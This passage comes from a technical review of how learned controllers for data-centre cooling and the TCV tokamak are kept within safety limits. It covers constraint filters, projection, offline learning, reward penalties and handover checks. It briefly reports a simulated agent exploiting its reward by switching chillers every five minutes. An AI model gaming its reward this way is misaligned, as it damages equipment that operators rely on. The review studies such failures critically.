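Luo and colleagues say only that the other symbols are a mixture of measurements and values chosen by the manager. The formula can be read as a sliding limit. As $o_1$ rises from $l_2$ to $h_2$, the inner part falls from $l_1$ to $h_1$. The outer part adds 3 degrees of tolerance and caps the limit at $h_3$. If $o_1$ were the outdoor temperature, for example, the formula would require colder water on hotter days, as an experienced manager might. Before the added tolerance, the limit might fall from 48 °F on a 60 °F day to 42 °F on a 90 °F day.

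Constraints that were sensible individually could conflict. For example, one rule might require more water flow than another allowed for the number of pumps running. The team discovered such conflicts when BCOOLER produced no action in some control cycles. They traced the rounds of filtering, found that the constraints had removed every candidate action, and worked with Trane to identify which constraints were necessary.

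Comparing BCOOLER's decisions with the SOO's exposed other mistakes in the constraints. Several times the SOO took an action that BCOOLER would have chosen if its constraints had allowed it, so the team and Trane relaxed those constraints. Some observation constraints were so tight that the SOO violated them too.

All these mistakes were limits that were too strict, which are easier to find than missing limits because they can empty the list of candidate actions. If a limit were missing, BCOOLER would run the plant in a condition that nobody had thought to forbid, and someone would have to notice the problem. An optimiser is more likely than the SOO to reach such a condition because it searches for low-energy settings that the plant may never have used. Regular comparisons with the SOO gave the team a chance to spot unusual behaviour, but Luo and colleagues do not report finding a missing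 limit this way.

Software can also misapply a correct limit. In the first building's data, the team found sensors that used different units from the constants in the constraints. If a limit of 45 °F were applied to a sensor that reported in Celsius, the software would not register a violation until the water reached 113 °F. The team also found missing data, stuck sensors and physically implausible readings. They compiled these problems into a checklist, which made the process much quicker at the second building.

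### Models that ignored the controls

The most serious modelling fault was that the early networks, trained on the SOO's unvaried logs, ignored the actions. Such a network predicts the same temperature for every candidate action, so the temperature constraint either passes them all or rejects them all.

The fault would not have shown up as a high prediction error, because the test data also contained few changes of setting. The spread between the ten networks would not reliably reveal it either, since all ten could learn to ignore the actions in the same way.

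The team therefore tested how the predictions responded to changes in the actions. In one test, they started from a moment when the chiller setpoint was 42 °F, raised or lowered the setpoint by 0.5 °F and left every other input the same. They then compared the predicted change in energy use with the change they expected. In another, they changed the number of chillers from two to one. In the plant's data, two chillers used more power than one at a load of about 200 tons, but less at 800 tons.

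Engineers' knowledge and the historical data eventually gave the team a few dozen such relationships. Software generated many individual tests from them, and the team combined the results into a single score:

$$\text{score} = \underset{\text{relationships } r}{\text{average}}\;\; \underset{\text{data points } d}{\text{average}}\;\; \frac{|\text{predicted change}_{d,r} - \text{expected change}_{d,r}|}{\text{norm}_r}.$$

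Dividing by $\text{norm}_r$ puts different quantities on a comparable scale, and a lower score is better. This score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. The team accepted a higher ordinary prediction error to get a model that responded correctly to its controls.

After the tests, the team selected fewer inputs and divided the networks into towers, which made the predictions more sensitive to the actions. The networks still failed to learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use, so the team stopped training on the SOO's logs and used only data from BCOOLER's own operation, discarding about ten times as much data as they kept. As with Google's server-floor controller, a small amount of varied data was more useful than a large amount of steady data. But a safety filter intended to prevent bad actions then had to learn from experiments on an occupied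 building.

The score has weaknesses as a safety test. Because it is an average, a new model could score better overall by predicting energy more accurately, even if it predicted water temperature less accurately. The tests also cover only relationships that the engineers already knew about, and they change one setting at a time, while BCOOLER can change several together. Luo and colleagues do not say whether each day's retrained model had to pass the tests or whether only new designs did.

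### A fixed rule for the number of chillers

The team did not trust the networks to choose how many chillers to run. Frequent starts and stops wear out chillers, so one constraint prevented them from turning on and off more than once every two hours. Two hours covers 24 decisions, but the networks predict only the next three. If BCOOLER turned off a chiller because the next 15 minutes looked fine, this constraint could leave the building with too little cooling for the rest of the two hours.

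Luo and colleagues wrote rules for the number of chillers, based on engineers' knowledge of what was safe and an analysis of past data. The rules set the number first, and the learned part of BCOOLER then chooses the remaining settings. The team did not let BCOOLER control the order in which the chillers ran.

In later simulations without such a rule, Wong and colleagues trained agents to run two chillers for 12 hours at a time. The reward favoured low power use, a comfortable building and equal use of the two chillers. One agent learned to turn the chillers on and off every five minutes, because the reward for equal use was zero until both had run, and rapid switching raised it immediately. This would damage real chillers. When Wong and colleagues added a penalty for frequent switching to the reward, the agents struggled to learn any useful behaviour.

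A second design prevented rapid switching by allowing the agent to switch chillers only once an hour. But it sometimes turned both chillers off to save energy, and the building became too warm. A two-level agent gave the best results. Its upper level learned when to change chillers, and its lower level adjusted their temperatures. It used each chiller for a few hours at a time and consumed 10% less energy than the agent that switched every five minutes, though that agent earned a slightly higher reward. However, the two-level agent had only learned to switch less often, and nothing prevented it from switching again after five minutes. BCOOLER's hand-written rule is less flexible but much easier to check.

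The rule may have reduced BCOOLER's savings. Chervonyi and colleagues call how many chillers to run the most important decision in running a cooling plant, because chillers use the most power. The BCOOLER team took that decision away from the learned model, much as Google accepted smaller savings in return for a narrower operating range.

### Results of the two trials

Each trial lasted about three months, in a season when the weather was changing between warm and cool. BCOOLER and the SOO controlled the plant on alternating days. The team discarded the two hours after each handover to keep one controller's effects out of the other's results. They then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the two controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time the plant had spent in each group.

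BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the SOO at one site and 13% less at the other. Luo and colleagues do not say which figure belongs to which building. Rawat assigns the 9% to the university and the 13% to the commercial building because the paper introduces them in that order. The team had tuned the SOO before the trials, so savings over a typical plant's rules might be larger. But BCOOLER's reward counted only the chiller plant's energy. If warmer water made fans elsewhere in the building use more energy, the savings for the whole building would be smaller.

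BCOOLER's trial was well designed by the standards of the field. Khabbazi and colleagues judged that 71% of the papers they reviewed used methods that could give unreliable savings estimates. Many projects compared a real controller with a simulated baseline, which tended to show larger savings, whereas the BCOOLER team measured both controllers on the same plant. Only 27% of the commercial tests with a reported duration lasted a month or more. The more reliable commercial trials cut costs by an average of 13%, so BCOOLER's energy savings are plausible. However, Luo and colleagues report their savings without confidence intervals, as do most papers in the review.

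The safety results are much more limited. Luo and colleagues report that BCOOLER satisfied the observation constraints most of the time, at a rate comparable to the SOO's, averaged over one of the two trials. This average does not show how large the worst violation was or how long it lasted. Matching the SOO is also a fairly weak test, because the team wrote the constraints for BCOOLER and the SOO was not designed to satisfy all of them. The standard also changed, because the team corrected some constraints that had proved too tight.

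If the team also excluded the two hours after each handover from the constraint results, those results leave out about 8% of the total time, including the period when a change of controller is most likely to cause trouble. Luo and colleagues do not report how often control passed from BCOOLER to the SOO, or how often the BMS altered BCOOLER's actions.

The trials did not isolate the filter's contribution to the constraint results. They were too short to test BCOOLER with and without each safeguard, because every version would have had to run through a wide range of weather and load. The results therefore reflect the combined effect of the filter, the chiller rule, the BMS checks and a team of engineers who watched closely and fixed problems as they arose.

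## What other ways of enforcing limits have been tried in data-centre cooling?

BCOOLER's filter checks a list of up to 100,000 candidate actions. A server room with 11 air-cooling units, each with a fan and a water valve, has 22 continuous commands. Limiting each command to four values would still give about 18 trillion combinations, so 100,000 candidates would cover almost none of them.

Two other approaches, projection and offline learning, do not need a list. Projection replaces the action a policy proposes with the nearest one that meets the limits. Offline learning trains the policy on logs or in a simulator, so the policy does not have to experiment on the plant.

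### Moving an unsafe action to the nearest safe one

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues developed a projection method in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), with data-centre cooling as one of their main examples. All of them worked at DeepMind, and one, Cosmin Paduraru, later worked on BCOOLER.

Their method begins with a simple forecast. Let $\bar c_i(s)$ be the present value of a constrained quantity, such as the temperature of a cold aisle. After action $a$, the forecast for the next step is

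$$\bar c_i(s') \approx \bar c_i(s) + g_i(s)^\top a.$$

The vector $g_i(s)$ gives the change in the quantity per unit of each command. A small neural network calculates these sensitivities from the plant's state, so they can change with conditions, but at any given moment the forecast is linear in the commands.

When the policy proposes an action $\mu$, the safety layer looks for the closest action whose forecasts all respect their limits $C_i$:

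$$a^* = \arg\min_a \tfrac{1}{2}\|a - \mu\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar c_i(s) + g_i(s)^\top a \le C_i \;\text{ for every } i.$$

If no more than one limit affects the answer, a short formula gives it:

$$\lambda_i = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\bar c_i(s) + g_i(s)^\top \mu - C_i}{g_i(s)^\top g_i(s)}\right), \qquad a^* = \mu - \lambda_j\, g_j(s),$$

where $j$ is the limit with the largest $\lambda$. The top of the fraction is the predicted overshoot. If there is no overshoot, $\lambda$ is zero and the policy's action goes through unchanged.

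As an invented example, take a cold aisle at 24.5 °C with a limit of 25 °C. The two commands are changes in fan speed and valve opening, in steps of 10 percentage points. One step up on the fans cools the aisle by 0.3 °C and one step up on the valve cools it by 0.4 °C, so $g = (-0.3, -0.4)$. To save energy, the policy proposes $\mu = (-2, -1)$, which would slow the fans by 20 points and close the valve by 10. The forecast is $24.5 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 25.5$ °C, an overshoot of 0.5 °C. Then

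$$\lambda = \frac{0.5}{0.09 + 0.16} = 2, \qquad a^* = (-2, -1) - 2\,(-0.3, -0.4) = (-1.4, -0.2).$$

The safety layer slows the fans by 14 points and closes the valve by 2, and the new forecast is exactly 25 °C.

The nearest safe action isn't always the one that uses the least energy. In this example, slowing the fans by the full 20 points and opening the valve by 2.5 would also give 25 °C, and would probably use less energy because fan power rises with the cube of fan speed. BCOOLER's filter compares the energy use of the actions that pass, whereas projection uses only their distance from the proposal.

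### What projection assumes

A corrected action puts the forecast temperature exactly at the limit, so if the forecast's errors were as likely to be high as low, the real temperature would exceed the limit after about half of the corrections. Dalal and colleagues therefore give the safety layer a stricter limit than the real one, which also leaves room for momentum in the system. This margin stays the same however unfamiliar the conditions are, whereas BCOOLER's grows when its ten networks' predictions differ more.

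The forecast must also be close to linear over the range of possible actions, and it covers only one step. Dalal and colleagues argue that physical systems like cooling plants change smoothly enough to justify both simplifications, but acknowledge that in general an action can have much later consequences that a correction at the last step could not undo.

The short formula fails when two limits matter at once. Suppose a second aisle is at 24.6 °C and responds only to the fans, by 0.5 °C per step. The policy's proposal would take it to 25.6 °C. The second aisle's $\lambda$ is 2.4, against 2 for the first, so the formula corrects for the second aisle alone. The corrected action, $(-0.8, -1)$, brings the second aisle to 25 °C but leaves the first above the limit at 25.1 °C. A general optimisation solver can handle several limits together but takes more computation. Dalal and colleagues also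 suggest merging related limits into one, for example by modelling only the distance to the nearest wall, though they tried this only in the simplest of their tasks.

In two of those tasks, an agent moved a ball towards a target, and in the other two it steered a spaceship between walls. None involved a cooling plant, even a simulated one. The ball's speed responds to commands in a first-order way, like heat transfer, and the spaceship's position in a second-order way, like pumped water. With the safety layer, the agent never crossed a boundary during reinforcement learning in ten runs of each task. When Dalal and colleagues instead penalised the agent for approaching a boundary, many episodes ended in a crossing, however wide they made the penalty zone.

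The count of zero excludes an earlier phase, in which Dalal and colleagues collected data to train the forecasts. For each task, they ran 1,000 episodes of random actions, ending an episode if the agent crossed a boundary. They compare these endings to a backup controller taking over in a real plant, so the backup there would have to protect the equipment during data collection.

As with BCOOLER, steadier data was less useful. When the team held one random action throughout each episode, measured forecast accuracy improved but the safety layer worked less well.

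*Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (2017) offers a more careful way to gather varied data. The method starts from an action that operators know to be safe, such as running the fans and water flow very high, and calculates a region around it in which the controller can explore freely with a chosen probability of staying safe. Exploring around such an action uses extra energy, and the data may come mostly from an overcooled room, which would make them little help in predicting how the room behaves near its temperature limit.

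*Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) describes a version of projection for cooling that uses thermodynamic models to make the forecasts. Because these models are based on known physics, they should predict unfamiliar conditions better than a fitted network would. Even so, the claimed benefit is fewer safety violations during learning, not zero.

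### Learning from logs in a production data centre

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, deployed a controller, trained only on logs, in a large commercial data centre in China. It ran for more than 2,000 hours in total between January and December 2024, in two server rooms that hosted a video-sharing website. The company Global Data Solutions supported the experiments, partly funded the work and employed four of the authors.

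The logs came from the PID controllers that normally ran the air-cooling units. They covered 20 months in one room and 15 in the other, at five-minute intervals. Because the controller never explores, nothing corrects the value function before deployment if it overestimates actions that the logs do not contain. The team therefore trained the policy to balance three terms, which in simplified notation are

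$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,w\,Q(s, \pi(s)) \;-\; \|\pi(s) - a\|^2 \;-\; \ell(s, \pi(s))\,\big].$$

The first term rewards actions that have a high value under the value function $Q$. The second pulls the policy towards the logged action $a$. The third penalises disagreement between two learned models of the room, one that predicts its next state and one that works backwards from that state. Raising the weight $w$ can save more energy but lets the policy move further from the logged actions.

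The temperature limits appear only in the reward. The main limit is a cold-aisle temperature of 25 °C, and the penalty for each sensor is proportional to $\ln(1 + e^{T-25})$, where $T$ is the sensor's reading in °C. The logarithm equals 0.31 at 24 °C, 0.69 at 25 °C and 1.31 at 26 °C. As in Google's server-floor controller, a large enough energy saving could outweigh a small violation. A similar penalty applies to the temperature of the air leaving each unit. Zhan and colleagues concede that penalties may not be enough to ensure safety in some special conditions.

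A server inside the data centre runs the policy and writes its fan and valve commands directly to the cooling units every five minutes. Zhan and colleagues describe no check on these commands and no automatic fallback. They smooth the commands by averaging the policy's latest output with the previous four. If the policy's output for a fan jumped from 50% to 100% and stayed there, the first command would be 60%, and the fan would reach full speed 20 minutes later. Smoothing prevents erratic commands but delays the response to a sudden rise in heat.

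The most important safeguard may have been the data centre operator's refusal to let the team control a whole room at first. The team began with four cooling units in each room, then controlled six, and finally all 10 or 11. PID controllers ran the remaining units and could have compensated for a mistake by the learned policy. The team also inspected the policy's recommendations before letting it act.

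Zhan and colleagues report no violations of the temperature limits and savings of 14% to 21%. In a two-day comparison, the learned controller used less energy than the PID controllers and kept the cold aisles slightly cooler. It ran the fans more slowly and opened the valves wider.

The savings calculation compares the energy used by the air-cooling units with the energy used by the servers, and leaves out the chillers and cooling towers that supply the cold water. In the first room, the units drew only about 25 kW, against roughly 550 kW for the servers. The team checked that the water temperature and pump frequency stayed stable after the learned controller took over, but did not report the chillers' energy use.

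The evidence for full control is also limited. The 21% figure comes from comparing 24 hours in November with a few hours of PID operation in May. The 20% figure for the second room comes from 55 hours. In a better comparison, each controller ran for 14 days in a row, but only four units were under learned control. Both controllers kept the nearby aisles below 25 °C, so the trial did not show that the learned controller was safer.

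The team ran riskier comparisons on a testbed of 22 servers and one cooling unit, with a stricter limit of 22 °C. The team's own controller had no violations in its six-hour runs, but conservative Q-learning, a standard offline method that lowers its value estimates for unfamiliar actions, controlled temperature poorly. Training on logs removes the danger of exploration but does not by itself make the resulting policy safe.

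BCOOLER's team had to abandon logs recorded under the plant's ordinary rules. Zhan and colleagues succeeded with logs from PID controllers, although these also covered a narrow range. The PID controllers may have varied the fans and valves more than BCOOLER's rules varied their setpoints. The structure of Zhan and colleagues' model probably also helped, because it linked each sensor to nearby cooling units.

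Another way to compensate for poor logs is to build known relationships into the model. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) discusses monotonicity constraints, which prevent a model from learning errors such as a greater heat load reducing cooling power. These constraints rule out such errors in advance, whereas BCOOLER's engineers tested for them after training. The constraints work only where a relationship always has the same direction, so they don't suit the effect of a second chiller, which can raise or lower power use.

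### Training in a simulator

Meta trains its cooling controller in a physics-based simulator because a single miscalculation in a live data centre could cause problems such as a loss of power (Meta, 2022). In the method described in Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), each simulated run starts from conditions recorded at a real site. The software tries different actions, keeps those with the best results and trains the policy to reproduce them.

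The policy has controlled cooling in a live pilot since 2021, but it sets only how much air the supply fans deliver. The site's building management system still conditions that air, within limits of 18 to 30 °C and 13% to 80% relative humidity. The learned controller has no command that could change these limits.

Too little air can overheat a server even if the air leaves the fans at the right temperature, because hot exhaust then leaks back into the cold aisle. To prevent this, Meta's engineers aim to limit the temperature rise in the cold aisle, or to keep its pressure above that of the hot aisle. Meta describes these goals as part of the simulation and doesn't mention a live check that enforces them or say what happens after a violation. In the pilot, the engineers compared the policy's airflow with the BMS's original setpoint, so the old calculation was probably still available as a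 fallback.

Meta reports that the pilot reduced fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average, and that temperatures never went out of specification. These are the company's own figures from one region. Two years later, Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) reported that the company had extended the method to its air-cooled data centres.

One of Zhan and colleagues' arguments for learning from logs is that the gap between simulators and real data centres makes simulator-trained policies very hard to deploy. Meta's experience weakens this argument, because the company has used such a policy for years. But Meta's policy controls one setpoint, while Zhan and colleagues' policy controls up to 22 fans and valves whose effects overlap, so simulator errors could matter much more for theirs.

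A simulator can also check commands during operation. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for a platform developed at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and at the Chinese company Alibaba. Several policies propose actions, and each action is tested in a digital twin, a simulation that engineers keep matched to data from a particular plant. If an action would break a limit, the software replaces it with the nearest safe action. An expert can then approve the choice, change it or switch to a conservative backup policy.

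This design has more layers than either live system, but much less evidence supports it. The limits are 18 to 27 °C at the server inlets and 30% to 60% relative humidity. Zhang and colleagues report full compliance and energy savings of up to 4.09%, but both results come from the digital twin, which they also used to train the policies and discard those that broke the limits. An error in the twin could therefore make an unsafe policy look safe at every stage. The twin matched the plant's recorded data with average errors below 3%, but this is little evidence that it is accurate at settings the plant has never used.

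Expert approval could catch some of these errors, but approving every action would bring back the workload of Google's advisory system.

| System | Limits | Where the limits apply | Response to a violation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline learning in two Chinese server rooms | 25 °C in cold aisles, and a cap on the temperature of air leaving each unit | Penalties during training | No automatic response described | Over 2,000 hours of live control |
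| Meta's air-cooled data centres | Supply air at 18–30 °C and 13–80% humidity; cold-aisle temperature rise or pressure | BMS for the supply air; simulator for the aisles | Not described | Live pilot since 2021, later extended |
| DCVerse | Server inlets at 18–27 °C and 30–60% humidity | Penalties during training, then a check in the digital twin | Projection before the action; conservative backup policy | Simulation of a real site |

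### Liquid cooling and the trials in Singapore

The newest AI servers produce too much heat for air cooling to be practical, so operators pump coolant directly to the chips. Meta writes that most of its newest AI data centres use this method. In 2024, the company planned to extend its learned controller to future AI sites, but in its 2026 account it mentions the controller only for air-cooled buildings.

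Much of the public work on learned control of liquid cooling is still done in simulation. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark from Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gives researchers a digital twin of the cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge, so they can compare controllers without risking the machine. These comparisons don't test the controllers on a real plant.

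Tao (2024) reported in *In new trial, STT GDC uses AI for smart data centre cooling* that the operator STT GDC would run a live trial in Singapore of closed-loop control by Phaidra, a company that sells AI control systems. Some of the chosen sites combine air and liquid cooling, according to Intelligent Data Centres' *ST Telemedia Global Data Centres collaborates with Phaidra*. TelecomTalk's *STT GDC Partners with Phaidra to Pilot AI-Based Cooling System in Singapore* gives estimated savings of 10%, possibly rising to 30%, but these estimates predate the trial and don't measure safety.

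In a different Singapore project, the data-centre company BDx (2026) raised the setpoints at one live site from 23 to 25 °C under a national standard for tropical data centres. It reports 7% less cooling energy and no downtime. BDx also installed an AI-driven digital twin to tune the cooling, but in its announcement it attributes the saving to the programme of higher setpoints. A learned controller that saves 7% by letting a room warm up may therefore be doing no more than an operator could do by changing the setpoint manually.

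Better evidence may come from a planned national testbed in Singapore. JTC, a government agency that develops industrial land, describes it as a compact data centre with real computing loads, where operators will be able to swap in their own control algorithms. Researchers could test a failing controller there, which commercial operators are unlikely to allow.

### Choosing a method

Filtering suits a plant like BCOOLER's, which has many complicated limits and minutes between decisions. A filter can apply any rule that software can evaluate, including limits that change with the weather and choices such as whether to run one chiller or two. Projection handles such choices badly because the nearest safe action might be to run 1.4 chillers, and rounding that to a whole number could break the limit again.

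Projection is better than filtering for continuous commands such as fan speeds and valve openings, especially when decisions must be fast. The short formula needs only a few multiplications for each limit, so it could run thousands of times a second. Projection also always returns an action, whereas a filter can reject every candidate. But if no action meets all the limits, projection still returns an unsafe one, and the software has to detect this and trigger a backup.

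Offline learning makes most sense where experiments on the plant are unacceptable and good logs exist. It is weakest in conditions the logs do not cover, such as a failed pump or an unusual heatwave, which are also when good control matters most. It affects only how the policy learns, so designers can combine it with a filter or projection during operation, preferably one that does not rely on the same logs.

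## How was the TCV plasma controller kept within limits?

Meta's simulator-trained policy sets one airflow value, while the building's own control system controls air temperature and humidity. The policy that Degrave and colleagues trained for the TCV tokamak had far more freedom. It set the voltage on every control coil, and most of the limits its designers describe applied only during training.

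### One network for all the coils

A physicist first specifies the plasma's target current, position and outline for each moment of a shot, which is a single tokamak experiment. The team then uses reinforcement learning to search for a policy that meets these targets in the FGE simulator, and runs the resulting network on TCV without adjusting its weights. Training on TCV itself would have taken far too long. A TCV plasma lasts at most three seconds, after which the machine needs 15 minutes to cool down and reset, according to DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control*.

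At each step the network receives 92 measurements: magnetic flux from 34 wire loops, the local magnetic field from 38 probes, the currents in the 19 coils, and the difference in current between the two ohmic coils. The ohmic coils drive the plasma current as one winding of a transformer drives current in another. The network also receives the targets for that moment, including 32 points on the desired plasma boundary. It has about 266,000 parameters. It has no memory, so the voltages it outputs depend only on the latest measurements and targets.

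TCV's conventional controller uses switching matrices to allocate coils to separate tasks, as *Kinetic Equilibrium Prediction at TCV using RAPTOR and FBT* (2026) describes. Typically, two combinations of external coils control the plasma's vertical and radial position, and a coil inside the vessel, the G coil, provides vertical stability. An engineer who limits one of these loops knows roughly which coils and which part of the plasma's behaviour the limit will affect. The learned network does not divide tasks among the coils in this way. Degrave and colleagues found, for example, that it could sustain the plasma current with a varying mixture of ohmic and shaping coils, which conventional designs usually keep separate. Felici (2022), in *Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts the usually clear link between a conventional controller's parameters and its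 performance with a "black-box agent".

The learned design also leaves out equilibrium reconstruction, a calculation that a safety check would need. Conventional shape control uses it to estimate the plasma's boundary in real time from the magnetic readings. Degrave and colleagues ran it only after each shot, to measure how well the controller had done, so during the shot the controller produced no boundary estimate that other software could compare with a limit. Adding real-time reconstruction is feasible, since Felici reports that modern versions take under a millisecond, but that is up to ten control steps.

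### Limits that end a simulated run

Termination conditions were the main way of keeping the controller within limits. The simulator divides each 0.1 ms control step into five smaller steps and checks the conditions at every one. If a condition is met, the run ends, and the agent receives a large negative reward and loses all the reward it could have earned by continuing.

Degrave and colleagues name two operational limits they enforced this way, the maximum coil current and the edge safety factor. The safety factor is the number of times a field line goes the long way around the ring for each time it goes the short way. If it falls too low at the plasma's edge, the plasma tends to become unstable and disrupt. Felici gives two more examples of termination conditions: the plasma moving too far from its target, and the simulator's equations failing to converge.

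A failure to converge happens only in simulation, when the simulator can't calculate what the plasma would do. Stopping the run there is part of what Degrave and colleagues call "learned-region avoidance", the use of rewards and terminations to keep the policy out of states that the simulator represents badly. Without it, the agent might learn a manoeuvre that earns a high reward only because the simulated physics is wrong. Google's cooling system similarly eliminated actions whose effects it could not predict with confidence, but it made that check every five minutes during operation, whereas the TCV team relied on behaviour the network had learned before the shot.

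Because each simulated run ends when it reaches a limit, the policy gets no practice at bringing the plasma back from outside the limits. Degrave and colleagues do not discuss this drawback. If a disturbance pushes the real plasma past a limit, the network, which was not trained on such states, still sends 19 voltages every 0.1 ms.

The reward also discourages some bad states before any termination. Felici's list of reward components includes the currents in the shaping coils, the difference in current between the ohmic coils and a penalty for going outside the voltage limits. That penalty would be unnecessary if the network could not output an excessive voltage command. TCV's power supplies can't deliver more than their physical maximum, so the voltage delivered differs from the command when the command is above that maximum. On EXL-50U, a fixed formula scales the network's output to the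 allowed range, so no training is needed to enforce the limit.

The team converts each component to a score between 0 and 1 and combines the scores. A simple average would let the agent make up for a dangerous coil current with an accurate plasma shape. Degrave and colleagues therefore used formulas that give more weight to the worst score. Tracey and colleagues write one of them out:

$$\text{SmoothMax}(x, w, \alpha) = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i e^{\alpha x_i}}{\sum_i w_i e^{\alpha x_i}}.$$

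Here $x_i$ are the scores, $w_i$ their weights, and $\alpha$ is zero or negative. Suppose the shape scores 0.9 and the coil currents score 0.2, with equal weights. At $\alpha = 0$ the result is the average, 0.55. At $\alpha = -5$ it is 0.22, so improving the shape further would add almost nothing to the result until the coil currents improved. This method balances limits against performance better than adding up penalties does, but it still trades one against the other.

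Finding a suitable reward took several attempts. Tracey, speaking for Degrave and colleagues in 2023, said the team had to revise the reward design to achieve stability and upgrade the simulator to get a successful agent. The first goal was to sustain the plasma. Felici reports that the team eventually found one reward function that worked for most cases.

### Power supplies that stick at zero

When the current in one of TCV's coils changes direction and the controller commands too low a voltage, the coil's power supply can get stuck and deliver no current for an extended period. Losing the coil can make control less precise or even unstable.

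The simulator models a power supply with a delay and a voltage offset, but does not model the fault that can make it stick. Degrave and colleagues changed the reward to make coil currents near zero undesirable, rather than adding the fault to the model. A coil's current sometimes has to pass through zero to produce the required field, so the agent learned to raise the voltage when the current changed direction, so that it passed through zero quickly. On the real machine, the policy avoided stuck coils.

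Training the agent to keep power supplies from sticking when a current reverses takes little work, and it addresses a known fault that would be hard to model. A conventional designer could write a rule with the same effect, such as a minimum voltage whenever a current is about to reverse, but that rule might disturb the other control loops. The agent learned its solution while controlling everything else. However, the training only makes sticking less likely. If a supply sticks anyway, the network will receive a current reading of zero from that coil, and it was not trained to control the plasma with the other 18.

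### How far ahead the penalty reaches

The discount factor determines how early the agent starts to avoid a limit. Degrave and colleagues set it to 0.99 per 0.1 ms control step, so a penalty $k$ steps ahead counts for $0.99^k$ of its full size.

| Time until the penalty | Control steps | Share of its weight that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 10 | 90% |
| 10 ms | 100 | 37% |
| 50 ms | 500 | 0.7% |
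| 100 ms | 1,000 | 0.004% |

This is more than enough for vertical instability. In the strongly elongated plasma, with a growth rate of 1.4 kHz, an uncorrected displacement of 1 mm would grow to 10 cm in about 3.3 ms. A penalty that far ahead keeps 72% of its weight.

Limits that approach slowly are a different matter. The team scaled the reward so that one second of perfect control earns 100, or 0.01 per step. With the discount, perfect control for the whole of a long future is worth

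$$\frac{0.01}{1 - 0.99} = 1.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a termination carries a penalty of 5, and that one way of using the coils improves the reward by 5% but leads to a termination 50 ms later. The agent gains about 0.050 from the improvement and loses about $0.0066 \times (5 + 1) = 0.039$ from the termination, where the extra 1 is the future reward it forgoes. It therefore does better by accepting the termination. If the termination were 10 ms away, the agent would gain 0.032 and lose 2.2, so it would avoid the termination.

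An agent trained this way may not act to avoid a limit until a few tens of milliseconds before reaching it. That is probably enough time to reverse the current in a small shaping coil, but the ohmic coils are harder to keep within limits. Their current has to keep changing in the same direction to sustain the plasma current against the plasma's resistance, so it moves towards its limit throughout the shot. Using the ohmic coils sparingly in the first 100 ms might prevent a problem half a second later, but training gives practically no weight to a problem that far ahead.

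The risk was smaller than this arithmetic suggests. The reward components for coil currents apply at every step, so the agent can learn that a current is too high without waiting for a termination. Most simulated runs also lasted a full second, as long as the control period in the team's main demonstration, so a policy that regularly ran out of ohmic current would have shown up in simulation. The team also monitored the quality of the policy's final form during training.

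A higher discount factor would lengthen the agent's horizon. At 0.999, a penalty 50 ms ahead would keep 61% of its weight, although value functions generally become harder to learn as the horizon gets longer. The alternative is a rule that operates during the shot and works however short the controller's horizon is. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) describes a simple rule for TCV that begins an early, controlled reduction of the plasma current when the ohmic coils have little flux left.

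### Preparing for a machine that differs from the simulator

Keeping the policy within a limit in simulation is useful only if the real plasma responds similarly. The FGE simulator calculates the balance of forces in the plasma and the currents in the coils and vessel, but not how heat and current spread through the plasma. It describes the internal profiles with simple polynomials whose parameters the designers must supply. Degrave and colleagues did not know the true values of these parameters for a given shot, and DeepMind notes that TCV's condition can change from day to day.

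At the start of each simulated run, the software drew new values for the plasma's resistivity, its normalised pressure and the safety factor at its centre from ranges the team had identified in experimental data. The agent did not receive these values, so to earn a high average reward it had to find a policy that worked across the whole range. Engineers call this technique domain randomisation.

The team also gave the simulated sensors a delay and random noise, both fitted to data from a steady plasma. The simulated power supplies had a fixed delay, a fixed bias and a further offset that changed from run to run. Delays matter particularly for an unstable plasma, because a late correction may push it in the wrong direction.

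Two simplifications limit what the randomisation covers. First, the software held each parameter constant throughout a run, whereas a real plasma's resistivity and pressure change during a shot. The controller still coped with external heating that changed the pressure considerably. Second, the parameter ranges came from past experiments, so a plasma with a resistivity outside them would fall outside the policy's training, as an unusual heatwave would for a cooling controller trained on logs.

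Degrave and colleagues also kept the policy network simple by giving it no memory. Memory could have helped it correct small persistent errors, but the network might then have adapted too closely to the simulator's dynamics and failed on TCV. They gave memory only to the value network, which runs in training. Felici reports that training succeeded only with this arrangement.

### From the last simulation to the handover

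During training, the policy outputs an average voltage and a spread for each coil, and the software picks a random voltage from that distribution so that the agent explores different actions. On TCV the software uses only the average, so the same inputs always produce the same voltages. The controller therefore did all its exploring before it ran on the machine, whereas BCOOLER continued to explore on the live plant.

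The network must finish its calculation within 50 microseconds, half of each control step, because signal processing and logging take up the rest. Degrave and colleagues removed the calculations that only exploration needed, compiled the network into machine code and chose its structure to suit the processor's cache. They then benchmarked every compiled policy automatically to confirm that it always met the deadline. Timing affects safety because, with a growth rate of 1.4 kHz, a displacement grows by about 15% during a single missed step.

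The table of targets was compiled into the same program as the controller's code, so nobody can send the controller a mistaken target, or a better one, during a shot. A shot lasts a second or two, so a human operator could hardly have sent a better target in time anyway.

TCV's conventional controller handed over to the learned policy at a preset time, 87.2 ms into the first demonstration. The simulated runs started from a plasma state that the team reconstructed from the same moment in an earlier TCV experiment, so the policy normally took over in a state it had already started from thousands of times in simulation.

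A clock triggered this handover. Degrave and colleagues do not describe any check that the plasma was close enough to the expected state, or any way to keep the conventional controller in charge if it was not. Such a check would be fairly easy to add, because the conventional controller is already running and the check is needed only once. BCOOLER's operators, by contrast, had to flip a switch before the learned system could take control.

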